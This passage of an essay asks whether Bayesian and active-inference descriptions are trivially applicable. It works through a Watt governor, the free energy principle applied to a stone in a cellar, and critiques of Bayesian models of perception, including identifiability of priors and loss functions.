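(Baltieri and colleagues print a plus sign before the first term, but the original equation has a minus.) Everything so far follows from physics. The Bayesian derivation is meant to arrive at the last line, the engine's equation, in which the engine slows down in proportion to how far the arms are above ψ0.

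### The attributed model

Baltieri and colleagues now describe the engine "from the perspective of a governor", with a model of two equations:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ0) + w

The model treats the angle ψ as the governor's observation. A hidden state of the engine, x, produces this observation, with measurement noise z. Apart from random disturbances w, x returns on its own to the set point ψ0 at a rate that depends on α. Both w and z follow bell curves.

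The arm angle ψ and the balance angle ψ0 come from the physics. Baltieri and colleagues add the hidden variable, the relaxation rate α and the two noise levels, and they choose to treat ψ0 as something the governor expects. The terms z and w express uncertainty that the interpreter attributes to the governor, since the physical equations contain no randomness for them to measure.

### Free energy as prediction error

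Active inference describes perception and action as two ways of reducing a single quantity, variational free energy. In general, this quantity sets an upper limit on how surprising the observations are under the model. With bell-shaped noise and a belief summarised by its best estimate μ, it becomes a weighted sum of squared prediction errors, plus a term that does not depend on the estimate or the angle:

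F = ½ [π_z (ψ − μ)² + π_w (μ′ + α(μ − ψ0))²] + constant

The first error is the gap between the observed angle and the estimate. The second is the gap between how the estimate changes (μ′) and how the model implies it should change. The weights π_z and π_w are precisions (one divided by the variance of the corresponding noise), so an error counts for more if the interpreter assumes less noise.

Gradient descent changes a quantity step by step in the direction that reduces F most steeply. Changing the estimate μ counts as perception, and changing the observed angle by acting on the engine counts as action.

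Suppose the set point is 60 degrees, the arms are at 64, both precisions are 1 and the estimate μ has stopped changing. F is then lowest when μ = (64 + 60α²) / (1 + α²), so the relaxation rate α determines whether the estimate is closer to the arm angle or to the set point.

| Relaxation rate α | Best estimate of the hidden variable |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.96° |
| 1 | 62° |
| 10 | 60.04° |

The arms and the engine are the same in every row, but the estimate changes with α. It follows the observation when α is small, as one would expect of perception, but stays close to the set point when α is large, leaving most of the error for action to remove.

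### Matching the engine's equation

Baltieri and colleagues choose a very large α, which fixes the estimate at ψ0. Only action can now reduce the error, and gradient descent gives:

a′ = −k_a × (∂ψ/∂a) × π_z × (ψ − ψ0)

Here a is the action, k_a is a learning rate, which sets the step size, and ∂ψ/∂a is how much the action changes the angle. The equation has the same form as the engine's, since both multiply ψ − ψ0 by a negative number. Three further choices make these two numbers equal.

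| Quantity | Value chosen | What it corresponds to physically |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate k_a | 1 | Nothing |
| Effect of action on the angle, ∂ψ/∂a | sin ψ0 | Its sign is right, because a faster engine raises the arms, but its size is chosen for convenience |
| Precision of the observed angle, π_z | k/I | Measurable properties of the engine, with no connection to noise in the arms |

The result is a′ = −sin ψ0 (k/I) Δψ, exactly the equation for the engine's change of speed.

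Only the product of the three quantities matters, so a learning rate of 2 and half the precision would give the same behaviour. Observing the engine therefore cannot reveal how reliable the governor supposedly believes its arms to be. If an engineer doubles the flywheel's inertia, the attributed precision also halves, as though the governor had come to trust its arms less, even though they are no noisier than before.

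While the load is constant, the estimate stays at ψ0 however the governor's arms move, so the belief, like the doorstop's, never responds to evidence.

A change of load causes a different problem. When someone attaches the extra looms, ψ0 falls from 60 to 53 degrees, and the attributed belief changes with it, before the engine has slowed or the arms have moved. The same physical state of the governor then corresponds to two different beliefs, which a state mapping does not allow. The interpreter could avoid this by counting the looms as part of the system, but it would then be hard to call the beliefs the governor's.

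Physics still constrains the sign. If someone reversed the linkage so that rising arms opened the valve, the engine would run away from the balance point. The interpreter could not match this by choosing a negative precision, because a variance cannot be negative, and would instead have to attribute the belief that a faster engine lowers the arms. Since an attributed model may be false, even the sign constrains the interpreter only if the model has to agree with the real machine.

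### Swapping the agent and the environment

In the derivation, the observation is the angle of the governor's arms and the action is a change in the engine's speed. Baltieri and colleagues remark in a footnote that one could equally treat the engine as the agent. Under this reading, the equations stay the same, but the governor is the engine's environment, and the engine acts to control what it observes there.

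The engine and the governor form a loop in which each affects the other, and being half of a loop does not make something an agent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to identify the agent from the mathematics. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge a similar near-symmetry in their theorem about regulators, where the observer decides which side to call the agent.

Baltieri and colleagues suggest looking for an asymmetry in how the two sides interact, but leave this for future work. Virgo and colleagues mention other possibilities, such as studying every possible division into agent and environment, or scoring the divisions numerically. One could also favour systems that maintain themselves, as living things do. That would be a reason to treat a bacterium as the agent and the surrounding water as its environment, but it would not help us choose whether an engine or its governor is the agent,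 since neither maintains itself.

### Does the Bayesian description predict anything new?

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, propose that it is warranted to say a system *has* a model if doing so leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made otherwise. They think the governor is better described as *being* a model of its environment, from an outside observer's point of view, than as having a model that it uses for inference.

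The derivation does not pass this test. It ends with an equation that engineers already had, and Baltieri and colleagues chose its constants to agree with that equation. Someone who knew only the Bayesian description would even miss an important fact about governors, which is that they can make an engine unstable. The two linearised equations imply that a disturbance dies out only if:

bI/m > 2G/ω0

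With too little friction, the governor's arms react too late and overshoot, and the engine speeds up and slows down in ever larger swings. The Bayesian derivation assumes that the angle changes in fixed proportion to the action, with no delay, so it predicts that every disturbance fades smoothly, however little friction there is. Adding the real equation for the arms restores the swings, but then the prediction comes from the physics rather than from the Bayesian derivation.

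A Bayesian description normally makes at least one distinctive prediction, that a system relies less on a source of evidence when it becomes less reliable. Suppose the hinges wear out and the arms start to rattle. An agent that weighted its evidence properly would react less strongly to each change in the angle. But the linkage still moves the valve just as far for a given angle, so the prediction is false. The interpreter can protect the description by keeping the precision at k/I, but then "precision" no longer refers to reliability.

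These failures are not evidence against Bayesian descriptions of other systems. If a device measured the rattling and adjusted the linkage accordingly, describing it as estimating its own noise could help an engineer predict its behavior under untested conditions.

### A useful tool that fits almost everything

Baltieri and colleagues attribute a model to the governor without claiming to have discovered beliefs in it. They call looking for that model inside the governor a "category mistake", because the noise terms and the large α belong to the observer's description. They compare this to explaining Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges, by saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and then applies the right force. They give the same warning about claims about the brain, many of which rest on data that are merely consistent with such a model.

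They worry more broadly that almost any system can be described as minimising prediction error, so a theory of cognition built on such descriptions may explain little. The governor alone cannot establish this, but the method clearly extends to much simpler systems. A cup of tea cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's. If the room is at 20 °C, an interpreter can say that the tea expects to be at 20 °C and acts to reduce its prediction error, with the cooling constant as the precision. A swinging pendulum would need a more elaborate model, because it moves fastest as it passes through its resting position, where the error would be zero.

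Baltieri and colleagues nevertheless defend active inference as a mathematical tool. It gives researchers a common language for results from control theory, neuroscience, psychology and physics, and Baltieri and Buckley had already used it to describe PID control, a standard engineering method. A formalism can be valuable even if it fits almost everything. Differential equations, for example, are useful even though they describe systems as different as cooling tea and orbiting planets.

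But astronomers explain a planet's motion with a particular differential equation and with quantities, such as masses, that they can check in other ways, not just by saying that it obeys some differential equation. A claim that the brain minimises prediction error needs the same kind of support, such as noise levels measured separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Seth and colleagues hold that by adding such detail, researchers can move gradually from a useful description towards a claim about real mechanisms. For the governor, the added detail would be the hinges, the linkage and the friction, which the control equations already include.

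## Stones and other simple objects: taking the beliefs from the environment's statistics

Baltieri and colleagues had to invent the governor's hidden variable and choose its noise levels to get the right answer. The free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's general theory behind active inference, is meant to spare the interpreter such choices. According to Millidge, Seth and Buckley's *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), its central claim is that one can interpret the inside of any self-organising system as performing, on average, a simple Bayesian inference about the outside, provided that the system meets two conditions.

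The system and its surroundings must be in a steady state. Their configuration may keep changing, but the probability of finding them in any given configuration stays the same. There must also be a Markov blanket between inside and outside, such as a cell's membrane or the receptors and muscles around a nervous system. A boundary is a Markov blanket if, once we know its state, the state of the inside tells us nothing more about the outside:

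P(outside | boundary, inside) = P(outside | boundary)

The model in this inference is the actual statistical relation between the system and its surroundings, which an observer can measure.

### A stone in a cellar

*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) works out the case in which every variable follows a bell curve. The derivation doesn't require the system to be alive, so we can apply it to a stone in a cellar where the air temperature drifts at random around a fixed average. The outside variable is the air temperature, the boundary variable is the temperature of the stone's surface, and the inside variable is the temperature of its core. We measure all three in degrees above or below their long-run averages.

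Suppose that the surface is a Markov blanket, and that long records show the following. When the surface is at b, the air is at 2b on average and the core is at 0.5b on average. To read the core as a belief about the air, we work back from the core to the surface and then out to the air. An average core temperature of 0.3 goes with a surface temperature of 0.6, which goes with an average air temperature of 1.2. In general:

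centre of the belief = 4 × average core temperature

Da Costa and colleagues call this function the synchronisation map. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together, and the factor of 4 is the covariance of the air and surface temperatures divided by the covariance of the core and surface temperatures. The full belief is a bell curve centred on the map's value, as wide as the spread of air temperatures at a given surface temperature. When the core is at its average for the current surface temperature, this belief is exactly the Bayesian posterior for the air given the surface, and it minimises variational free energy, the quantity that represented prediction error in the governor's case.

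The map works only if any two surface temperatures with the same average core temperature also have the same average air temperature. It would fail for a core so well insulated that its temperature never changed, because one core temperature would have to correspond to many air temperatures. But the condition is easy to meet, since it holds with probability 1 if the inside has at least as many variables as the blanket and we pick the strengths of the statistical links between them at random.

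### What the interpreter no longer chooses

The prior is now the long-run distribution of air temperatures, and the likelihood is the distribution of surface temperatures at each air temperature. An interpreter who multiplied the core temperature by 5 instead of 4 would make a measurable mistake. Da Costa and colleagues also take goals from the statistics by interpreting an agent's steady state as its preferences, so the stone's goal would be to stay near its usual temperature.

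This is a substantial answer to the charge of free choice because it denies the objection's second premise, that the interpreter may choose every part of the interpretation. But the interpreter still chooses where to draw the boundary and which variables to record. For example, someone who counts the outer centimetre of the stone as part of its inside will attribute a different belief to it.

The principle is also weaker than the consistency condition. The counter's posterior after one flip becomes its prior for the next, but the stone's prior is always the same long-run distribution, and its belief depends only on the present surface temperature. If the surface has been warming for an hour, a good reasoner would use that when estimating the air temperature, but the stone's belief, as defined here, doesn't reflect it. Da Costa and colleagues suggest extending their treatment from single states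 to whole trajectories, which would bring it closer to filtering.

### What the air believes about the stone

The two conditions do not distinguish the inside from the outside, so the map also works in reverse. An average air temperature of 1.2 goes with an average core temperature of 0.3, so we can read the air as believing that the stone's core is at about 0.3. As with the engine and its governor, the mathematics does not determine which side is the believer. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) accept this result in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*. They say that the boundary is symmetrical, so a thing's environment is also an agent that models the thing.

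The map concerns averages, and the stone is rarely exactly at its average. Suppose that at any given surface temperature the core varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the surface at 0.6, the core might be at any of these temperatures:

| Core temperature now | Centre of the belief about the air | Average air temperature, given the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
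| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Only the middle row gives the right posterior. An ideal reasoner who knew only the core temperature would not use the map either. If the surface temperature has a standard deviation of 1, they would multiply the core temperature by about 3.4, because an unusually warm core is partly due to chance.

We can avoid the problem by attributing the belief to the average core temperature instead of the actual one. But we calculate this average from the surface temperature. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, therefore doubt that the inside, rather than the blanket, encodes the belief. By the definition of a blanket, the core can never be a better predictor of the air than the surface.

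### Gaps in the original argument

Friston's paper of 2013, *Life as We Know It*, had attributed beliefs to the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues reconstruct its argument in six steps:

1. Describe the system's motion as a drift towards more probable states, combined with a circulating motion that leaves the probability unchanged.
2. Describe the motion of the inside without any circulation that links it to other groups of variables.
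3. Assert that each internal state determines a belief about the outside, such that the motion of the inside also reduces free energy.
4. Infer that small changes to the inside do not alter the gap between this belief and the Bayesian posterior.
5. Infer that the gap is zero.
6. Conclude that the inside appears to have solved a problem of Bayesian inference.

Biehl and colleagues give counterexamples to steps 2, 3 and 5. The stone example shows the error in step 5. Every core temperature could be read as the same belief, that the air is 1,000 degrees above its average. Changing the core temperature would then change neither the belief nor the gap between the belief and the posterior, so this trivial interpretation satisfies step 4 even though the belief is absurd and the gap is enormous.

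They also found that Friston and his colleagues had used two definitions of a Markov blanket. The 2013 paper required that inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, while later papers required the statistical independence defined above. Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the air affects the stone's surface and the surface affects its core, with no influence in the other direction and some random fluctuation in each. The air and the core don't affect each other directly, so the surface meets the 2013 definition. But if the air is now warm and the surface is still cool, the surface was probably even cooler shortly before, and the core, which lags behind it, is probably cool too. At any given surface temperature, warmer air therefore goes with a slightly cooler core, so the surface doesn't meet the later definition. In a simple linear version, with equal noise and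 equal rates throughout, the remaining correlation between air and core is about −0.04. It disappears if neighbouring parts influence each other equally in both directions.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied to an earlier version of the critique. They agree that the two definitions differ and that early accounts did not make this explicit, and they restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both. On step 5, they argue that the size of the gap does not matter if it is roughly the same everywhere, because a constant gap does not affect the motion, but they admit that nothing guarantees this. Their reply preserves the description of the motion but weakens the claim about belief. If an accurate belief and a very inaccurate one go with the same motion, we cannot tell from the motion which one the stone has.

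Friston and colleagues also say that the beliefs belong to average internal states, not to the state at any given moment. They compare this to how neuroscientists average many brain responses to the same stimulus. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different proposal from the 2013 one and accept that their counterexamples do not apply to it.

### How often the conditions hold

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tested the newer versions on very simple systems. Each variable in these systems drifts back to its average, is kicked at random, and is pushed by some of the other variables in proportion to how far those variables are from their own averages. The variables are divided into outside, sensory, active and inside groups. The sensory and active variables form the boundary, and the outside and inside variables do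 not push each other directly. Aguilera and colleagues assume the pushes are weak and calculate the steady state as a series in the strength of the pushes.

With only the first term of the series, the boundary is a Markov blanket. The second term adds a dependence between inside and outside wherever the same boundary variable pushes both. The boundary is then still a blanket only if the parameters happen to cancel or the connections follow special patterns, such as a one-way circle, and in general even these patterns fail when the pushes are stronger. The violation can be small. With pushes of strength 0.1 and noise of unit size, the extra term is 0.0025, compared with 0.05 when one variable pushes another directly. Aguilera and colleagues accept that the blanket condition can hold approximately in very weakly coupled systems.

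The principle's derivation also requires that no circulating motion link the different groups. Aguilera and colleagues show that this forces all influences between groups to be symmetrical. Living things break this symmetry because they keep their insides different from their surroundings by exchanging matter and energy with them unequally. The theory began as an account of brains, yet a stone at the same temperature as its cellar comes much closer to the required symmetry than a bacterium does.

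Their last objection applies even where all these conditions hold. The principle describes the average motion of a system at a given boundary state, which differs from how the average state changes over time. In simulations with two outside variables, two inside variables, one sensory variable and one active variable, they compared the most likely outside state with a path that followed the average motion. The path wandered off at random while the most likely state did not, even when they reduced the noise to a very low level. They compare this to knowing that a population on average maximises the number of genes it passes on, which tells us very little about what any one animal will do next.

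### A claim about everything or about very little

These results leave defenders of the principle with a dilemma, because conditions strict enough to exclude stones also exclude most of the systems that interest biologists.

In *The Markov Blanket Trick* (2021), Raja and colleagues argued that the free energy principle covers both too much and too little. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, summarises the first complaint as being that one can draw a Markov blanket around almost any system after the fact and redescribe whatever it does as inference, which makes the claim hard to falsify. The second complaint is that the principle applies only to systems with Markov blankets, and some interesting systems have none. Candle flames are a difficult case, because their boundaries shift and their material is constantly replaced. Ramstead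 (2022) responds to this second complaint in *One person's modus ponens*.

Ramstead finds the argument valid but rejects its premise that some interesting systems lack blankets. He cites a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a blanket between a system's parts approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. These are "soft" blankets, which allow some dependence between the parts, though the amount tends to zero as the system grows. If the proof applies as widely as Ramstead says, it answers the complaint that the principle covers too little. But it strengthens the complaint that the principle covers too much, because a property that nearly every large system has cannot distinguish a brain from a stone.

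Ramstead and colleagues accept this. They say that anything coupled to another thing has a model of it in the "very trivial sense" that its state estimates the other's statistics. They suggest "estimator" as a less loaded word than "belief", and they present the whole description as an as-if attribution. They also compare the principle to calculus, which no experiment could refute, although experiments can refute a particular model built with it. This position is consistent, but it concedes most of what the objection claims about stones. The depth of a puddle estimates last night's rain in the same sense, and calling that a belief adds nothing to saying that the two are correlated.

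Ramstead and colleagues do claim a special status for the principle. They argue that it is mathematically equivalent to the principle of maximum entropy, a standard method in physics for choosing the least biased distribution that fits what one knows. But they concede that in any application, most of the explanation comes from the specific model. So the specific model would have to show what a brain has that a stone lacks.

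In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues trace the trouble to a shift between two uses of "Markov blanket". "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are tools for analysing a statistical model. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries in the world, such as the one between an organism and its environment. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model does not show that a Friston blanket exists in nature. Seth and colleagues agree that confusing the two is dangerous, but here too they think that added detail can take a model gradually from one to the other. For a cell, the detail might be that it produces its own membrane. Because a stone does not, details like this could distinguish it from a cell, though the blanket alone would not.

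*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many of the criticisms arise because earlier work considered only static blankets. It proposes blankets that can move and change with the object, which would extend the principle to things like flames.

Pearson tested moving boundaries of this kind in a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse. Spots of one chemical grow, compete for the other and divide, rather like simple organisms. Pearson located each spot's boundary afresh in every snapshot, and in about 96,000 observations compared the concentration in the spot's core with the concentration just outside. The correlation was −0.24. Holding the flow of chemicals across the boundary constant weakened it only to −0.19, whereas a blanket would have brought it close to zero. On a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence, holding the flow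 constant made the dependence 73 per cent stronger, because the flow depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides, and anyone who knows the difference between two numbers can work out one from the other. Holding the concentration at the boundary constant instead reduced the dependence by only 19 per cent.

When Pearson instead held constant a thicker band of the surrounding chemicals, about as wide as a spot's radius, the inside was almost independent of everything beyond the band. But a thinner band was enough for disks of the same size drawn in the gaps between spots, where there was no object. Diffusion over short distances produces this kind of blanket everywhere, so having one does not distinguish the spots from their surroundings, let alone show that they infer anything. The simulation covers only one set of chemical conditions, and other variables might form a thin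 blanket. Still, it is a clear instance of the dilemma, since the narrow boundary fails the test and accepting the wide one would mean attributing beliefs to an empty patch of liquid too.

### Whether a believer can be wrong

Tying the model to the real environment also makes the model correct by definition, which is a drawback even for a system that meets every condition. The stone's core may be too warm on a particular occasion, but its model of how air and surface temperatures go together cannot be wrong. Suppose someone moves the stone to a kitchen where a surface temperature of b goes with an average air temperature of b instead of 2b, while the core still averages 0.5b. Once the new statistics apply, an average core temperature of 0.3 stands for a belief centred on 0.6, not 1.2. The model has changed to match the kitchen, although the stone itself is the same.

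Virgo and colleagues, by contrast, allow the attributed model to be false, and the two approaches attribute different beliefs to the counter fed strictly alternating heads and tails. When the counter is in state 1, under the two-coin interpretation it believes heads is more likely to come next. But tails always follows state 1 in the actual sequence, so an interpreter who took the belief from the environment's statistics would say that the counter is certain of tails.

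The triviality objection arises because we are free to attribute false models, but without that freedom some ordinary mistakes are hard to describe. A fish bites an angler's lure because it mistakes the lure for prey. If we took the fish's beliefs from the statistics of a pond where most glittering things are lures, it would correctly believe that it was about to bite a hook. We could instead take the statistics from the waters in which its ancestors evolved. This would tie the model to facts and still allow the fish to be mistaken, although someone would have to decide which past environment counts. A stone has no ancestors that natural selection favoured for how they responded to the air, so on this version of the proposal it would have no model.

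## Human perception: the charge of Bayesian just-so stories

Psychologists have an advantage over researchers who ask what a fish or a stone believes, because in a laboratory they can control how often each stimulus appears, how blurred it is and how mistakes are penalized. They can then compare people's answers with those of an "ideal observer", a calculation that makes optimal use of a prior, a likelihood and a loss function. The two often agree closely, and many researchers have concluded that perception, movement and even memory are near-optimal Bayesian inference.

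Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that this agreement proves little. They accept Bayesian statistics but object that researchers often choose the prior, the likelihood or the utility function after seeing the results, so different results would have led to a different Bayesian model but the same conclusion. This is the triviality objection applied to the systems for which people most want the Bayesian description to be informative.

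### Slow objects and early dives

One of Bowers and Davis's examples is the illusion that objects move more slowly when they contrast poorly with their background, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained it in 2002 with a prior that favours slow movement. Low contrast makes the likelihood less precise, so the prior counts for more and lowers the perceived speed. Weiss and his colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. To match the size of the illusion as well as its direction, they added a function that converts the contrast of the stimulus into perceived contrast. Bowers and Davis can find no justification for this function except that it improves the fit.

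Later experiments found that people often overestimate the speed of fast-moving, low-contrast objects. A prior for slow movement predicts the opposite. Stocker and Simoncelli replied in 2006 that their version of the model could fit such data too, "with a prior that increases at high speeds". Bowers and Davis complain that the only motivation for the new prior is the data it has to fit.

Their other example concerns penalty kicks. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but the great majority dive before they know. Kickers score most often when they aim high and to one side, but they usually shoot low. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie argued in 2009 that both are behaving optimally, because they also care about how they will feel if they fail. Goalkeepers feel worse if they concede while standing still than while diving, and kickers feel worse if they miss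 the goal than if their shot is saved. Bowers and Davis find this analysis reasonable. But if goalkeepers had waited, the same researchers could have called them optimal at preventing goals.

Researchers could check either adjustment independently, for instance by measuring how fast things usually move or asking goalkeepers what they mind most. Without such a check, the prior for speed and the goalkeeper's utility function are no better supported than the governor's "precision", which Baltieri and colleagues set to whatever value gave the right equation.

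### Rivals that predict as well

Even a Bayesian model whose parts are all fixed in advance might succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with Bayes' rule. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students to predict, among other things, how long a man would live if he was now 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. The students' answers were often close to the ideal ones calculated from real statistics. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei then matched the results equally well with a model that used only two remembered cases for each answer. In further experiments, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish found that the Bayesian model did better than the two-case model. Bowers and Davis reply that nobody had tried a plausible alternative. Students may know that people live to about 75, and add a few years if the man is already older.

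People sometimes do worse than an ideal observer would. If 70 per cent of the cards in a pack are marked A and the rest B, guessing A every time is the best strategy and is right 70 per cent of the time. Most people instead guess A on about 70 per cent of trials, so they are right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. They did this even in an experiment where no pattern could have helped them, which counts against one Bayesian explanation, that they are looking for a pattern in the sequence. Bowers and Davis prefer a small neural network that learns only from its errors and roughly follows the rule "repeat a guess that worked, change one that failed". The network also guesses A about 70 per cent of the time, without any assumption added to produce that result.

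Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, add that researchers choose which tasks to report. In one study, people judged whether towers of blocks would fall, and their answers fitted a model that combined Newton's laws with some error in seeing where the blocks were. Marcus and Davis applied the model to a balance beam, which obeys the same laws. The model predicted almost perfect answers, but many children and untrained adults get such problems wrong, often because they count the weights and ignore their distance from the pivot.

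Marcus and Davis also show that predictions can depend heavily on a detail of the prior. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to guess the length of a poem from the position of a friend's favourite line. They took poem lengths from a real collection, but assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in the poem. In a list of favourite passages that Marcus and Davis examined, most came from the beginning or the end, and last lines were about twice as common as first lines. Someone who allows for this makes quite different predictions. The question about a film that has earned $10 million so far has a similar flaw, since films earn most of their money early and a film still showing has probably taken most of its total already. Modellers who use real statistics therefore still have to decide which statistics the person has in mind.

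### What the modellers say they claim

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, defend Bayesian modelling much as Ramstead and colleagues defend the free energy principle. Experiments can refute a particular model, with its stated prior and likelihood, but not the framework behind it. Scientists may still abandon a framework that stops producing useful models. Rival frameworks are just as flexible. Neural network designers, for example, choose the architecture, the learning rule and the training examples, and usually say less about those choices than a Bayesian must say about a prior.

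On this account, the objection is right that "people are Bayesian" is an empty claim, but "people expect objects to move slowly" is an ordinary hypothesis. Griffiths and colleagues add that few Bayesian modellers believe the brain works through Bayes' rule step by step. The models describe the problem people face and what a good solution would look like, much as aerodynamics explains the shape of a bird's wing without describing its muscles.

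They also dispute the charge that Bayesians avoid comparisons, citing a study of visual search that tested Bayesian models against seven non-Bayesian ones. As for the cards, they point out that in other tasks people match the *posterior* probabilities, which is harder to explain as a habit learned from rewards. People might draw a single sample from the posterior and act on it, which makes sense if the benefit of being right is small compared with the effort of drawing more samples. One way to draw such samples is a version of "repeat a guess that worked, change one that failed". So the mechanism Bowers and Davis propose as an alternative to Bayesian inference resembles a method their opponents propose for approximating it.

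In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), Bowers and Davis say they never accused Bayesian models of having more free parameters than others. They had stressed the models' flexibility because Bayesians so often claimed their models were less flexible. They agree that a framework should be judged by what it produces. But they think a different prior and likelihood would often explain the same data equally well, in which case a good fit is weak evidence even for the modest hypothesis that people hold the particular prior in the model. They also doubt that readers took away a modest hypothesis from articles with titles such as "Motion illusions as optimal percepts".

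Jones and Love had made a related charge in 2011. According to Hahn's summary in *The Bayesian boom* (2014), they argued that most Bayesian models are poorly constrained because their builders measure neither mental processes nor the environment, and that many of the models repeat claims already made in theories of mental mechanisms. Jones and Love used the term "Bayesian fundamentalism" for the view that one can explain the mind by studying only the problems it faces. Leading Bayesians replied that nobody holds this view.

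Hahn defends Bayesian models by looking at individual studies. In one, participants judged where on a map a body was likely to be, given reports from witnesses who were not fully reliable. The task fixed the prior probabilities, so the modeller had nothing to adjust. The same is true of many experiments from the 1960s in which people drew coloured poker chips from bags of known composition. These cases answer the charge that Bayesian models are unfalsifiable by nature. But without the freedom to adjust priors, the models can fit less well. People in the poker-chip experiments usually changed their minds in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. An interpreter could still read them as Bayesian by attributing distrust to them, as in Noor and Yang's model.

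A 2002 experiment by Ernst and Banks is less open to the charge of being a just-so story. They asked people to judge the height of a ridge by looking at it, feeling it, or both. They first measured how reliable each sense was alone, with four levels of visual noise. These measurements gave them the likelihoods, which they used to calculate how well an ideal observer would do with both senses together. For example, if a person's visual estimates have a variance of 1 and their estimates by touch a variance of 4, the best combination gives vision a weight of 0.8 and touch a weight of 0.2. This reduces the variance to 0.8, lower than for either sense alone. People's actual performance was very close to the ideal. Bowers and Davis do not accuse this study of fitting a model after the fact, but they object that other procedures might combine the two senses equally well.

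### Two observers with the same slope

When nobody has measured the likelihood separately, researchers have to infer it from people's answers. They may not be able to, because several combinations of prior, likelihood and loss function might fit those answers equally well. Statisticians call the combination identifiable if it is the only one that fits best.

Suppose that a person has to guess the position of a hidden target on a line after a brief flash near it. The targets cluster around the 20 cm mark. If the prior and the sensory noise both follow bell curves, the ideal guess is a weighted average of the flash's apparent position and the centre of the prior. Over many trials this gives:

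average guess = slope × true position + (1 − slope) × centre of the prior

slope = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

With a prior variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the slope is 4/5 = 0.8. With variances of 16 and 4, it is 16/20, which is also 0.8. A person with sharp eyes and firm expectations and a person with poor eyes and vague expectations can therefore both, on average, judge a target at 25 cm to be at 24 cm. Because the slope depends only on the ratio of the variances, more trials of this kind will not distinguish them. Researchers use the same formula for judgements of time, as in *Body-part specificity for learning of multiple prior distributions in human coincidence timing* (2024).

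The experimenter can separate them by shifting each flash a random distance, which adds noise of a known variance, say 3.

| | Prior variance 4, noise variance 1 | Prior variance 16, noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average guess for a target at 25 cm | 24 cm | 24 cm |
| Slope with the added noise | 4/8 = 0.5 | 16/23 ≈ 0.70 |
| Average guess with the added noise | 22.5 cm | about 23.5 cm |

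The second person has vaguer expectations and relies less on them, so the added noise changes their guesses less. Dividing the added variance by the difference between 1/new slope and 1/old slope gives the prior variance. For the first person this is 3 / (2 − 1.25) = 4.

The calculation assumes that people know how much noise the experimenter has added. If the second person thinks the added variance is 12 instead of 3, their slope will be 16 / (16 + 4 + 12) = 0.5, the same as the first person's. If they always overestimate the added noise by a factor of four, the two slopes will agree at every noise level. Since an attributed model may be false, an interpreter who looks only at slopes can always say that the second person overestimated the noise in this way.

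The scatter of the guesses provides further evidence. Before the experimenter adds any noise, the first person's guesses for a given target have a standard deviation of 0.8 cm, and the second person's 1.6 cm. But an unsteady hand also scatters guesses, so the experimenter needs to measure its effect too, perhaps by asking people to point at a clearly visible target. Stocker and Simoncelli (2005), in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, used this kind of evidence when they extended the slow-speed model to cover how much people's judgements vary from trial to trial.

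The same problem of interpretation arises when practice makes participants better at judging time intervals. Researchers tend to assume that the participants' senses have become sharper, but *Learning a Bayesian prior in interval timing* points out that the participants may instead have learned which intervals to expect.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, warn that researchers trust these models to uncover hidden priors even though different combinations of components can give results that the usual experiments could not tell apart. They propose testing an experiment's design for this weakness. More recent work is less pessimistic. Wei and Hahn (2024) studied identifiability for models of perception in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*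 (2025) systematically examines whether one can recover the prior, the likelihood and the loss function from behaviour, and rejects the pessimism of much earlier research. The example of the two observers suggests how both views can be right. Average guesses at one noise level are consistent with a whole family of priors, but far fewer priors also fit data from several noise levels, the scatter of the guesses and a separate measurement of the hand.

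### What a mistake costs

The slope example leaves out the loss function, but with bell curves this often makes no difference. The best guess is the centre of the posterior whether the penalty for an error grows with its size, grows with the square of its size, or is the same for every miss. The interpreter therefore can't tell from the data which penalty the person cares about, but the choice among these three doesn't change the inferred prior.

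Unequal penalties for error are more troublesome. Suppose that the first person, with variances of 4 and 1, minds overshooting the target three times as much as undershooting it. The best guess is then the 25th percentile of the posterior, which is about 0.6 cm below its centre. Someone who minds both errors equally but believes that the targets cluster around 17 cm instead of 20 will also guess 0.6 cm lower, because the prior has a weight of 0.2 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The same guess can therefore be explained by either unequal penalties or a different prior, as with the lamp attached to the counter.

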